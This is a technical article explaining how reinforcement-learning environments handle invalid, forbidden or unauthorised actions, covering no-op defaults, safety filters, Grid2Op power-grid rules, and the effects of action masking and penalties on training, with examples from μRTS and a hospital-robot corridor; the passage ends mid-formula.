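# Invalid and unauthorised actions in reinforcement learning, and why doing nothing can be an unsafe default

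## Actions, permitted sets and the no-op

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. It acts on an environment, such as a board game, a simulated body, a real vehicle or a computer's file system. Real environments often don't carry out the action the agent chooses, although introductions to the subject mostly assume that they do. The action may be meaningless, impossible for the machine at that moment, or forbidden by a person. Time passes even when the action fails, so something still has to happen at that time step. Many designers substitute a no-op (short for "no operation"), an action that is meant to change nothing but quite often does change something.

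As an example, a delivery robot works in a hospital corridor, a row of ten cells with a wall at the west end and a storeroom door at the east end. At each time step the agent receives the state (the robot's cell, its speed and whether it carries a box) and picks an action such as *forward*, *back*, *wait* or *open door*. One step later it receives a new state and a reward, say −1 for every step and +10 for a delivery, and the loop starts again. The agent learns to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 8.1.

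The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets* (2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of feasible actions A(s) for each state s, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a discount factor, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and in this definition it gives probability only to actions in A(s), the permitted set. In the middle of the corridor, A(s) is {*forward*, *back*, *wait*}. Against the west wall, A(s) no longer includes *back*, and beside the door it also includes *open door*.

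Invalid actions are common in software because a neural network usually has a fixed list of outputs, one for every action that is possible in *some* state, whereas the policy in the formal definition can choose only from A(s). *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) puts the size of that list at 1,837,080 for the video game Dota 2. The paper's own experiments use a much smaller strategy game, μRTS, where each order begins by naming the map cell of the unit that will carry it out. Usually only two cells hold a unit that can take orders, so a random pick finds one of them 1 time in 8 on a 4×4 map and 1 time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

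In an older version of the model, which *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) follows, the agent may attempt any action in any state, and the transition probabilities cover attempts that do nothing or end in disaster. If the robot drives *back* into the west wall, it stays in the same cell with probability 1. Preconditions then serve mostly to save computation, because the planner can skip hopeless actions. Majeed's thesis *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines the two approaches, using a fixed action space with a valid subset that changes over time and that the agent needn't know beforehand. For example, a chess player can move their feet during a game, but this normally has no effect on the game.

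Both set-ups can describe the same robot, but in practice they differ in who has to decide what a failed attempt does. If the agent can take any action in any state, the modeller has to specify what *back* does at the wall. If the model only lists A(s), that result is unspecified, and a programmer has to decide what happens when the network picks *back* anyway.

The formal definitions also require A(s) to be non-empty. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) requires at least one available action in every state. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (2018) makes the same assumption, even though its available set can vary at random within a single state. The easy way to meet this requirement is to add *wait* to every state, and Majeed allows for a "no-action" action whenever the agent would otherwise have none. Adding such an action satisfies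 the formal definition but does not ensure that waiting is harmless.

### Five reasons why an action may not be executed

The command may be malformed or ambiguous. For example, the robot's interface accepts speeds between −1 and 1 metres per second but receives 40, or it receives "go to the door" in a corridor with two doors. The interface's parser checks for these problems, and often needs no information about the robot's location to do so.

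A well-formed command may be impossible in the current state, like *back* at the west wall. In a simulation, the simulator's rules determine which commands are possible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a box that the agent can push onto an empty tile; if the tile isn't empty, the move fails as though the agent had walked into a wall. In a physical corridor, no simulator blocks the command, so the robot's wheels spin against the wall.

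Some actions are against the environment's rules. For example, a traffic controller may admit only one robot at a time to a narrow stretch of the corridor, even though there is room for a second. In a computer game, the same engine enforces the rules and the physics, so the distinction between forbidden and impossible largely disappears. Huang and Ontañón's examples of invalid actions include both walking into a wall and buying an item without enough gold.

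Another category is actions that a safety filter, a component between the agent and the motors, predicts to be unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes this judgement as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if the filter has verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. To verify an action, the filter estimates the set of states it could lead to, including too many rather than too few. It then checks that every state in the set meets the safety requirements and allows at least one action that would continue to meet them.

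Such a filter can reject a safe action, but it never passes an unsafe one, provided its model covers everything the real system might do. A 0 therefore means "not proven safe", which is weaker than "dangerous". The filter might stop the corridor robot from passing a wheelchair even when there is ample room, because it has to allow for the wheelchair turning suddenly. Other checks are looser. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) uses feasibility models that may be only approximate, and it doesn't claim guaranteed safety.

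Finally, an action may be unauthorised. Suppose the storeroom lock works, the way is clear and nobody is near, but the robot's account has no permission to open the door. An access-control system decides this by comparing the identity behind the request with a list of permissions. μRTS has a rough equivalent in orders to units that belong to the other player, which Huang and Ontañón counted separately from orders to empty cells and to units already busy. The ban on such orders is just another rule of the game, but it resembles a permission check because the unit is able to move and the player isn't allowed to command it.

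Malformed, impossible and rule-breaking actions are all *invalid* because the environment can't carry them out as given. The environment can carry out unauthorised actions, as well as many actions that a filter rejects as unsafe.

The reason an action can't be carried out determines what would help. Rewriting a malformed command fixes it. If a person is blocking the way, the robot can try again in a few seconds. If the robot lacks a permission, trying again won't work until somebody grants it. Permissions also tend to be missing from the state the agent observes. If an administrator closes the storeroom to robots at night and the state doesn't include the hour, the agent sees the same door but gets different results. This resembles the randomly varying action sets in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*.

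### Four things called a no-op

*Zero input* sets every control signal to zero. Krasowski and colleagues note that this is what "taking no action" most often means in practice. *Held input* repeats the last command that got through. *Unchanged settings* leaves the lower-level controllers' targets as they were, and the controllers keep working towards them. With a *skipped turn*, the agent supplies no command for that step, and time passes.

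An example with the robot on a ramp shows how much these differ. The robot weighs 50 kilograms and has been rolling along a level floor at 1 metre per second, with the motor pushing at 20 newtons to cancel 20 newtons of friction. The floor then slopes downwards by about 3.5 degrees, which adds a pull of roughly 30 newtons. At that moment, the system rejects the agent's next action and substitutes a no-op.

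| No-op | What the motor does | Speed after 1 second | Speed after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero input | Nothing | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| Last input held | Pushes forward at 20 N | 1.6 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| Settings unchanged (target speed 1 m/s) | Brakes at 10 N | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Turn skipped | Depends on the motor electronics | Depends | Depends |

With zero input, held input or unchanged settings, the robot reaches a person standing three metres down the ramp within three seconds. The effect of an all-zero action vector depends on what the action controls. The zero-input row holds only because the action here is a motor force, so the robot coasts. If the action were a target speed, zero input would make the robot brake.

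One way to measure an agent's side effects is to compare the outcome with what would have happened under a passive policy, such as a robot standing still and moving no actuators. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that defining such a policy isn't straightforward, because suddenly stopping "may be anything but passive" if the robot is carrying a heavy box. If the robot cuts the torque in its arm, the box falls, but if it holds the last torque, the box probably stays up, at least while the robot stands still.

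A controller that sends commands over a wireless link loses some of them, so control engineers have compared two substitutes for a lost command: zero input and the previous input. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, modelled a system whose next state is a linear function of its present state and the input u(k) that reaches it at step k. If the command arrives, u(k) is that command. If it doesn't, u(k) is 0 under the zero strategy and u(k−1) under the hold strategy. Holding makes sense while the system is still correcting itself, because the best command is probably close to the last one, but once the system has settled it needs hardly any input, so zero makes more sense.

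Schenato derived the best controller for each strategy and compared the costs. Neither strategy always won, even for systems with a single state variable; the result depended on how often commands were lost and on how the cost weighed error against effort. *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses* (2020) calls holding better in most cases and attributes the popularity of zero input mainly to its mathematical convenience. Holding may well be the better rule of thumb, but Schenato's counterexamples show that it has exceptions. Schenato's formula also gives a critical loss rate for unstable systems, at or above which no linear controller of this type can stabilise the system with either default. For a one-variable system whose distance from its target grows by 20% per step when left alone, that rate is 1/1.2², or about 69%.

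Unlike the other defaults, a skipped turn doesn't determine what the machine does. Most training software hides this by pausing the simulation while the agent computes. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) removes the pause and has to add a default behaviour, β(s), to the MDP, which runs whenever the agent has no action ready. Its examples are remaining still and repeating the last action. So on a real machine a skipped turn becomes some other default, and if the designer hasn't chosen one, the motor electronics will determine it.

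Riemer and colleagues also work out how much reward an agent can lose in the gaps between its decisions. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy, and *inaction regret* is the part that comes from running the default instead of the best action. In the worst case, inaction regret grows in proportion to (T/d) × (d − e)/e, where T is the total time, d the time between the agent's decisions and e the length of one environment step. Suppose the corridor advances every 0.1 seconds and the agent decides every 0.5 seconds. In one minute the agent makes 120 decisions, and the default runs on the other 480 of the 600 steps, however much the agent is trained.

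The worst case assumes that the default is always a poor choice, but repeating *forward* in a long empty corridor does no harm. Faster computation also helps. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that inaction regret falls to zero if a network's layers run in parallel and each finishes within one environment step. The agent then acts at every step, though on slightly outdated information.

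### Three questions about any rejected action

The designer has to specify what the system executes in place of an invalid action. Majeed mentions mapping the invalid action to a valid one or treating it as no action. Theile and colleagues list three methods from earlier work: substitute a predefined action (a null action in one case), draw new actions until one is feasible, or take the feasible action nearest to the one the agent chose. If the designer specifies "a no-op", the specification is incomplete until it says which of the four no-ops is meant.

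Sometimes the agent receives only the next state. Suppose a robot orders *open door* and then observes a closed door. It would observe the same thing if the lock had jammed or the parser had discarded the command. A designer can add an error message that gives the reason, a negative reward, or both. The agent may also benefit from knowing about the default in advance. Majeed argues that if "no-action" is one of the agent's own actions, the agent can weigh the consequences of not acting in time when it chooses what to do.

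Learning algorithms commonly store the state, action, reward and next state for each step. Suppose the agent chose *forward*, but a person was in the way and the safety filter executed *wait* instead. If the algorithm records *forward*, it will attribute the consequences of waiting to *forward*. If it records *wait*, the record correctly describes what happened but omits what the agent tried to do.

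Existing systems differ in whether they record or penalise the action chosen or the action carried out. In the method of Theile and colleagues, the agent picks an abstract code, and a second network, trained beforehand, translates it into an action meant to be feasible. The stored row contains only the code. Schenato's cost function instead penalises the input that reached the machine, not the one the controller requested. If a controller requests 200 newtons but the link drops the message and the default input is zero, the request adds nothing to the cost.

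## What simulated environments do with an action outside the permitted set

The programmer of a simulated environment decides in advance what happens when an agent chooses an invalid action. Most environments use one of six responses. For each, the table shows what runs at that time step, what the agent receives, and which action the training program usually stores.

| Response | What runs | What the agent receives | What the training program stores |
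|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an error | Nothing, because the program halts | An error message, if the program catches it | Nothing |
| Silent no-op | A no-op | The next state and the ordinary reward | The rejected action |
| No-op with a penalty | A no-op | The next state and a lower reward | The rejected action |
| End the episode | Nothing more | A signal that the episode is over, often with a bad reward | The rejected action, in the episode's last row |
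| Clip to range | The nearest allowed value | The next state and the ordinary reward | The unclipped action |
| Ask again | Nothing until a valid action arrives | A rejection, with the state unchanged | The action that finally passed |

The rejected action appears so often in the last column because the usual interface between the two programs doesn't report which action ran. The training program sends an action and gets back an observation, a reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and a dictionary of extra information. It then stores the action it sent, unless its programmer arranges otherwise.

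### The responses in use

Raising an error helps with debugging because the program stops at the faulty action and the programmer can see where it came from. It's less helpful in training, where an untrained agent may make thousands of invalid choices. Early versions of Grid2Op, a power-grid simulator built by the French grid operator RTE, raised an exception when an agent sent an action with no clear meaning. According to the tutorial *2 Action GridManipulation.ipynb*, this also ended the episode immediately. According to the tutorial's current version, Grid2Op ignores such an action and carries on.

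Ending the episode makes more sense in a board game, where an illegal move has no natural result to simulate. In PettingZoo, a Python library of multi-agent games, an illegal move in chess ends the game and earns the player a reward of −1, the same as for a loss.

CybORG, the network simulator behind the CAGE cyber-defence competitions, combines a no-op with a penalty. According to *Invalid Actions*, part of the CAGE Challenge 4 documentation, the simulator accepts an action that makes no sense in the current scenario, converts it to a special "Invalid Action" and gives a reward of −0.1. In the page's example, a defending agent tries to analyse a computer whose hostname it doesn't know. The agent receives an observation with two entries, the action, now listed as InvalidAction, and a success flag set to false. It can tell that the attempt failed but not why. Because the observation includes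 the converted action, the training program could store either that or the original request.

Clipping only works for actions that have a size. In Grid2Op, an agent can curtail wind and solar farms by ordering them to produce less, and other power stations then have to make up the difference. Grid2Op's *Parameters* gives an example in which those stations can raise their output by at most 100 MW in one step, but the agent's orders require 110 MW. By default, this ends the episode. If the designer switches on LIMIT_INFEASIBLE_CURTAILMENT_STORAGE_ACTION, the simulator trims the action so that it requires only 100 MW, and the episode continues. The documentation describes this as "a bit 'cheating'", because the simulator uses exact knowledge of the next step that a real control room wouldn't have.

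Asking the agent again works only if the environment can be paused until a valid action arrives. It also risks an endless loop, because a deterministic policy always selects the same action in the same state unless the rejection adds something to its input. A stochastic policy can sample again from the same state, which is the redrawing method that Theile and colleagues list.

Flatland, a simulator in which agents drive trains over a rail network, rules out most invalid actions before the agent chooses. It has five actions: forward, left, right, stop and a no-op. Flatland's *Frame skipping and action masking* describes a vector of zeros and ones that marks which actions are available. On straight track, for instance, left and right are unavailable. The agent's network then gives the unavailable actions a probability of practically zero, so the chosen action, the accepted action and the stored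 action are the same.

Flatland also has an option called allow_noop. Setting it to false marks the no-op as invalid everywhere, which removes it from the agent's choices. The agent doesn't need the no-op because it can already tell a train to go forward or stop. But masking doesn't guarantee that a permitted action has its usual effect. A train told to go forward still stops automatically if it meets another train, and waits until the track is clear.

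### Grid2Op's rules and its default action

Grid2Op simulates a transmission grid in five-minute steps. Power stations, customers and lines meet at substations, and each substation normally has two busbars, which are conductors that serve as separate junctions. An agent can change the routes open to the power by switching a line on or off, or by moving a connection from one busbar to the other. It can't send power down a particular line, because the flow divides among all the open routes. Switching costs very little, but changing a power station's output is expensive.

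In 2019, RTE launched a series of competitions on this problem called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). The agent has to keep the grid running for weeks or longer. If any customer or power station loses its connection, the episode ends in a "game over".

Grid2Op's *Action* divides faulty actions into ambiguous and illegal ones. An ambiguous action has no clear meaning, such as an order to reconnect line 999 on a grid with 20 lines. An illegal action is clear but breaks a rule, such as an order to reconnect a line while people are painting its tower. The same order may be legal an hour later or in a scenario with looser rules, whereas Grid2Op forbids ambiguous actions under all rules. The documentation compares an illegal action to Pac-Man moving left into a wall, although the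 wall makes that move impossible, while a real control room could reconnect the line during the painting.

Grid2Op replaces both ambiguous and illegal actions with "do nothing". This is the type of no-op called *unchanged settings* earlier. All the switches stay where they are, but demand, wind and sunshine keep changing, and the simulator keeps generation and demand in balance.

Under Grid2Op's default rules, an agent can change at most one substation and one line's status per step, and it can do both in the same step. It can't charge or discharge a disconnected storage unit. *Rules of the Game* recommends loosening the rules at the start of training, so the agent can focus on the physics, and tightening them later.

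The rules also include cooldowns, waiting times that imitate the limits of real equipment. If the cooldown is three steps and the agent sends the same order for the same line five steps in a row, Grid2Op carries out the first order, rejects the next three, and carries out the fifth. A substation cooldown works the same way and blocks every change there, not just a repeat of the last one. Both cooldowns are off unless the designer sets them. But if an overload disconnects a line, the agent can't reconnect it for 10 steps by default, or 50 minutes of simulated time. Grid2Op also applies waiting times to lines that are out because of maintenance or a simulated attack.

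In Grid2Op, an action can start a cooldown without changing the grid. For example, if the agent orders a connected line to connect, the line stays connected, but the order still counts as an action on that line. This can be worse than "do nothing", because the cooldown prevents the agent from disconnecting the line a step later if it needs to.

After each step, Grid2Op's *Environment* returns a dictionary of extra information that includes flags for illegal and ambiguous actions and a message giving the reason, such as a substation still in its cooldown. A standard learning algorithm reads only the observation and the reward, not this dictionary. Some of Grid2Op's reward functions give a lower reward for an illegal or ambiguous action, so whether the no-op is penalised depends on which function the designer picks. If the reward ignores the rejection and the designer doesn't pass the message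 on, the agent sees only a grid on which its action had no effect. However, the observation includes the cooldown counters, so the agent could learn to predict rejections caused by cooldowns.

An agent can also test an action before sending it. Grid2Op's *simulate* function applies the action to a forecast of the grid and checks whether it is illegal or ambiguous. If the test fails, the agent can try something else within the same step, which gives it much of the benefit of being asked for another action. On the 14-substation test grid, each test takes about 1.6 to 17 milliseconds, depending on the software that calculates the power flow. All but one of the solutions that van der Sar and colleagues survey use simulation.

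### Rejecting a composite action whole

A single action in Grid2Op can contain several changes, and if one of them is illegal, the simulator discards them all. In one example from the documentation, an agent has just disconnected line 4. It then tries to rearrange the substation at one end of the line, and the new arrangement assigns that end to a busbar. This would reconnect the line during its cooldown, so Grid2Op rejects the whole rearrangement. If the programmer first removes the line 4 assignment with a Grid2Op helper function, the simulator accepts the rest.

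There is a good argument for rejecting the whole action when one part of it is illegal. Suppose an agent disconnects an overloaded line and, in the same step, changes a busbar so that a town gets its power by another route. If the busbar change is illegal and the simulator carries out only the disconnection, the town loses its supply. The simulator can't easily tell which changes depend on each other, and keeping the existing arrangement at least avoids a half-finished one that nobody intended. However, rejecting the whole action also means that a harmless mistake in one part can block an urgent repair in another.

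Grid2Op can also leave an action partly applied. Since version 1.12.1, an agent can attach its own function to an action, and this function changes the underlying grid model directly. If the function crashes halfway, Grid2Op replaces the action with "do nothing", but the changes made before the crash remain.

### A worked example of an overload

The loading of a line is the power it carries divided by its thermal limit, the most it can carry without overheating. Grid2Op immediately disconnects a line that goes far enough above its limit. The designer sets this threshold, which is twice the limit in the documentation's example. A smaller overload is allowed for two steps by default, but the documentation is inconsistent about the deadline. One entry has "after 2 time steps", and another has "more than" the allowed number of consecutive steps. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025),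 a benchmark built on Grid2Op, also describes it as more than two steps, so the example below uses that rule.

When a line disconnects, its power moves to the remaining lines. If this pushes another line over the threshold for immediate disconnection, that line disconnects too, and the process can repeat within a single time step. The extra information after each step includes the order in which lines disconnected, with 0 for a line that started the cascade, 1 for a line that disconnected just after it, and so on.

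Suppose a town draws 170 MW. Lines 1 and 2, each rated at 100 MW, carry 75 MW each. A longer line 3, rated at 80 MW, carries the other 20 MW. Then line 1 fails. For simplicity, assume that all its power moves to line 2, although on a real grid line 3 would pick up some of it.

The agent could solve the problem by rearranging the busbars at substation A. This would move 55 MW from line 2 to line 3, leaving 95 MW on line 2 and 75 MW on line 3, both within their limits. But the agent's action also makes a small change at substation B, and the rules allow changes at only one substation per step.

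| Step | The agent's order | What Grid2Op does | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Line 1 fails | 150 MW, overloaded for 1 step | 20 MW |
| 2 | Change A and B | Replaces the order with "do nothing" | 150 MW, overloaded for 2 steps | 20 MW |
| 3 | Change A and B | Replaces the order with "do nothing", then disconnects line 2 | Disconnected after a third overloaded step | Receives 170 MW, more than twice its limit, and disconnects at once |

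The town has no supply left, and the episode ends ten simulated minutes after line 1 failed. The agent had the right answer at step 2. If it had sent only the change at A, line 2 would have dropped to 95 MW, and the agent could have changed B at step 3. Under the stricter reading of the deadline, line 2 would have gone out of service one step earlier, and the agent would have had only one attempt.

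The order was illegal because of the rules, not the physics. Grid2Op has an alternative rule set that applies the limits separately to each area of the grid. Under those rules, the same order would be legal if A and B were in different areas.

When an action breaks the rules by affecting more than one substation, Grid2Op reports the error and lists the substations. A programmer could write a few lines of code that read this list and send the changes one at a time. Another option is to give the agent a fixed menu of actions that each change one thing. Grid2Op includes a tool for this, but it also rules out legal combinations, such as changing one substation and one line in the same step.

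### How long a grid survives when the agent does nothing

Researchers often compare their agents with one that does nothing at every step. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), this do-nothing agent kept the 14-substation grid running for 847 of 8,064 steps, or about three days out of 28. An agent based on AlphaZero, a board-game method that searches ahead through possible moves, averaged 7,486 steps at its best. With a simpler reward for survival, it reached 98.4% of the maximum.

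The do-nothing agent in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) ran for 158,437 steps over 100 episodes, an average of about 1,584 steps, or five and a half days out of a possible three weeks. Decision trees that imitated a trained neural network averaged about 4,728 steps and reached the end in at least half of their episodes. The two do-nothing results come from different sets of scenarios, so the gap between them means little on its own, but in both cases the grid typically collapsed well before the end of an episode.

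*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tested agents on grids with 5 and 14 substations, each with and without an opponent that attacks lines. Doing nothing also gave the worst result here, in all four set-ups. On the 5-substation grid without an opponent, every other agent achieved the best possible performance.

The competitions' scores are less informative on this point. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) notes that the do-nothing agent scores 0.00 by default on the robustness track of the 2020 L2RPN competition. That zero is a reference point and doesn't mean that the grid failed immediately. Some scenarios need no action. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that the easiest scenarios in the 2019 competition had no overloads for an agent that did nothing.

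All these figures are for an agent that never acts, which is a much harsher test than replacing an occasional invalid action with a no-op. The 14-substation grid lasted 847 consecutive steps without any action, so a single no-op at a randomly chosen step would usually have done no harm.

### Why doing nothing is often right on a healthy grid

When every line is well below its limit, nothing is about to disconnect, and an action can easily make things worse. Switching moves power onto other lines and may overload one of them. It can also start a cooldown, making the substation unavailable when the agent needs it. Marchesini and colleagues add that engineers disagree about how often operators can switch equipment without wearing it out, and that operators prefer to keep the original layout under normal conditions.

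The experiment tested this idea by adding a simple rule to three standard learning algorithms. The rule left the grid unchanged while every line was below 95% of its capacity, and the agent took over only when a line went above that. A second version used the quiet periods to restore the grid's original layout, one substation at a time. The table shows the average share of a month that each agent kept the 14-substation grid running, with 50 switching actions to choose from.

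| Algorithm | Agent acts at every step | Does nothing below 95% | Restores the layout below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7% | 86% | 74% |
| PPO | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| SAC | 17% | 56% | 16% |

DQN's improvement from 7% to 86% is large for a rule that only determines when the agent leaves the grid alone. Some of the gain may come from training, because an agent that acts only when a line is near its limit trains only on difficult situations and may get better at handling them. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of avoiding harmful actions on a healthy grid.

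Marchesini and colleagues conclude that doing nothing works better than restoring the original layout. Their results support this for the small grid in the table, but restoration, a simple corrective action, did better for all three algorithms in three larger grid environments, with 36 or 118 substations. With PPO on the 36-substation grid, survival was 6% without a rule, 17% with idling and 29% with restoration. Doing nothing is still better than letting a poorly trained agent switch things at random.

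L2RPN competitors had adopted a similar rule much earlier. One of the two winning entries in 2019 did nothing while line loading was below a warning level, and van der Sar and colleagues report that all later solutions used such a threshold.

If an agent acts only when a line is above 95% of its capacity, its actions can be rejected only then. On a healthy grid it already chooses to do nothing, so the do-nothing default takes effect only when the grid is under strain and one or two missed steps can be enough to lose a line.

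## How masking and penalties change what the agent learns

The default that replaces an invalid action also affects training, because the agent learns from what happens next. If the default is a silent no-op, the outcome is exactly the same as if the agent had chosen to wait.

### What a silent no-op teaches

Many algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. If the environment runs the no-op whenever the agent picks an invalid action, the invalid action and the no-op bring the same reward and the same probabilities for the next state. So Q(s, a) = Q(s, no-op) for every invalid action a. At the west wall of the hospital corridor, *back* has the same value as *wait*, and more training won't change that. Their values can differ only if the failed attempt changes something else, such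 as a counter of rejected commands.

Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, study how rejected actions affect the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates Q with a neural network. In their setting, a rejected action earns no reward and leaves the state unchanged, so its value is γ times that of the best action, where γ is the discount factor, usually between 0.99 and 0.999. If γ is 0.99 and the best action is worth 0.9, an invalid action is worth 0.891, and a valid step in the wrong direction, which the agent has to undo, is worth 0.882. The best action is worth only about 1% more than the invalid one, and the network needs a lot of data to estimate values that precisely.

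Silent no-ops also slow exploration. If an agent has ten actions, six of them invalid, and picks uniformly at random, it idles 60% of the time, or 70% if one of the four valid actions is itself a no-op. If the world stands still while the agent idles, the six invalid actions make exploration take 2.5 times as long. If the world keeps moving, the agent also misses chances to act.

Because the values are equal, an agent that needs to wait has no reason to prefer the real no-op. If a wheelchair blocks the way, a robot at the west wall may wait by choosing *back*. This works until the robot runs on a system that treats invalid actions differently. A physical robot would spin its wheels against the wall. *Open door* would be a worse way to wait, because a simulator might ignore the command for lack of permission while a misconfigured lock in the real hospital opens.

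An unmasked agent can also get stuck repeating the same invalid action. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) trained an agent to schedule jobs on machines in a simulated factory. To prevent such loops, they had the simulator pick a random valid action after each invalid one. On a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the unmasked agent's reward still fluctuated more than a masked agent's and ended lower.

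### How a mask changes the probabilities and the update

A policy network usually produces one score per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities:

π(aᵢ | s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Masking replaces the logit of each invalid action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before this step. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the invalid action gets almost no probability, and the valid actions share the rest in the same proportions as without masking.

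The mask also changes how the network learns. Policy-gradient algorithms nudge the logits to raise the expected reward. After the agent takes action i and collects total reward G, the nudge to logit i is G × (1 − πᵢ), and the nudge to every other logit j is −G × πⱼ. If G is positive, the action taken becomes more likely at the expense of the others. A masked action has πⱼ ≈ 0, so its nudge is close to zero. The mask also replaces its logit with a constant that doesn't depend on the network, which blocks the gradient completely.

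In an example from Huang and Ontañón, the network assigns a logit of 1 to each of four actions, one of which, a₂, is invalid. The agent takes a₀ and receives a reward of 1.

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ (invalid) | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability with a mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Nudge without a mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
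| Nudge with a mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

Masking uses an outside rule to change the policy's action probabilities, but Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked update is still the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy-gradient theorem applies.

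*Naive masking* draws the action with the mask but calculates the nudge without it, an easy mistake to make in code. In the example, every valid action earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn, and the correct nudges average to zero over the three valid actions. The naive nudges average +0.08 for each valid action and −0.25 for the invalid one. If the reward were −1, the signs would flip, and training would raise the logit of the invalid action, which the agent never tried. Subtracting the average reward first, as many algorithms do, removes the error in this example, which may help explain why naive masking often works in practice.

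### Penalties and masks in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared these methods in μRTS, on a simple task where a worker gathers resources and carries them to a base. The agent earns 1 point for each harvest and 1 for each delivery, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. They trained the agents for 500,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. The table shows the average score in the last ten games, over four training runs. "Mask removed" means the agent trained with a mask and then played without one.

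| Treatment of invalid actions | 4×4 map | 10×10 map | 16×16 map | 24×24 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Naive masking | 59.61 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 38.50 |
| Mask removed | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |
| No-op, no penalty | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| No-op, penalty of 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| No-op, penalty of 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
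| No-op, penalty of 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. In the paper's table, the time they needed to solve the task ranges from 8.67% on the smallest map to 18.38% on the largest, although the text gives roughly 12% for all maps. Naive masking took 49.14% on the largest map, and its policy changed much more between updates. Huang and Ontañón expect these larger changes to cause trouble on harder tasks. Naive masking scored high on the smallest map because its agents learned to cross the map for extra resources.

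Penalties worked only on the smallest map. On the largest, a random order goes to a usable unit 1 time in 288, or less than once per game. An untrained agent with a penalty of 1 would therefore lose about 199 points per game, while harvesting brings in about 40, so avoiding penalties affects its score far more than anything else it could learn. On the 10×10 and 16×16 maps, the penalised agents almost entirely stopped giving orders to unusable units, but they hardly harvested anything. A smaller penalty discourages exploration less, but it doesn't help the agent find the 1 order in 288 that goes to a usable unit.

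Without a penalty, invalid orders silently did nothing, and the agents kept giving them. At the end of training on the 24×24 map, they still sent about 199 orders per game to cells without a usable unit, as many as random choice would produce. On the 10×10 map, they sent about 103 orders per game to the other player's units. Random choice would produce about four, since the other player has one base and one worker on a map of 100 cells. Training had apparently created a habit of commanding units the agents didn't own. The agents had barely found any reward, so they weren't waiting for anything, but nothing in their experience discouraged the habit.

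The mask in this experiment covered which unit acts and which unit it attacks, but the agent could still order a move in an impossible direction. This partial mask was enough for a harvesting task because the main difficulty was choosing the unit. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, later trained agents to play the full game. There, masking the type of order but not its details had little effect, while masking the details as well improved performance considerably.

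### Why unmasked agents lose rare actions

Masks speed up exploration, and they can also keep an agent from unlearning valid actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent trained without a mask can unlearn a valid action before it reaches the first state where that action is useful.

In the hospital corridor, *open door* is valid in only one cell out of ten. A robot that starts at the west end tries it in the other cells and fails, so training lowers the action's logit there. But the network uses the same parameters for every cell, so the update also lowers the logit of *open door* in the cell beside the door, where the robot hasn't been yet. When the robot gets there, it hardly ever tries to open the door.

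The theorem assumes that each logit is a weighted sum of features, zₐ(s) = φ(s)·wₐ. Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that describes the state and wₐ is a list of weights for action a. In a neural network, φ(s) corresponds to the last hidden layer. The theorem has two conditions:

- In every visited state, the invalid action a is worse than the best valid action.
- The features of the unvisited state s\*, where a is valid, overlap with the features of the visited states, so that lowering the logit in those states also lowers it in s\*.

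If the logit of a in s\* falls by κ in one update, then

κ = η φ(s\*) · E[π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)]

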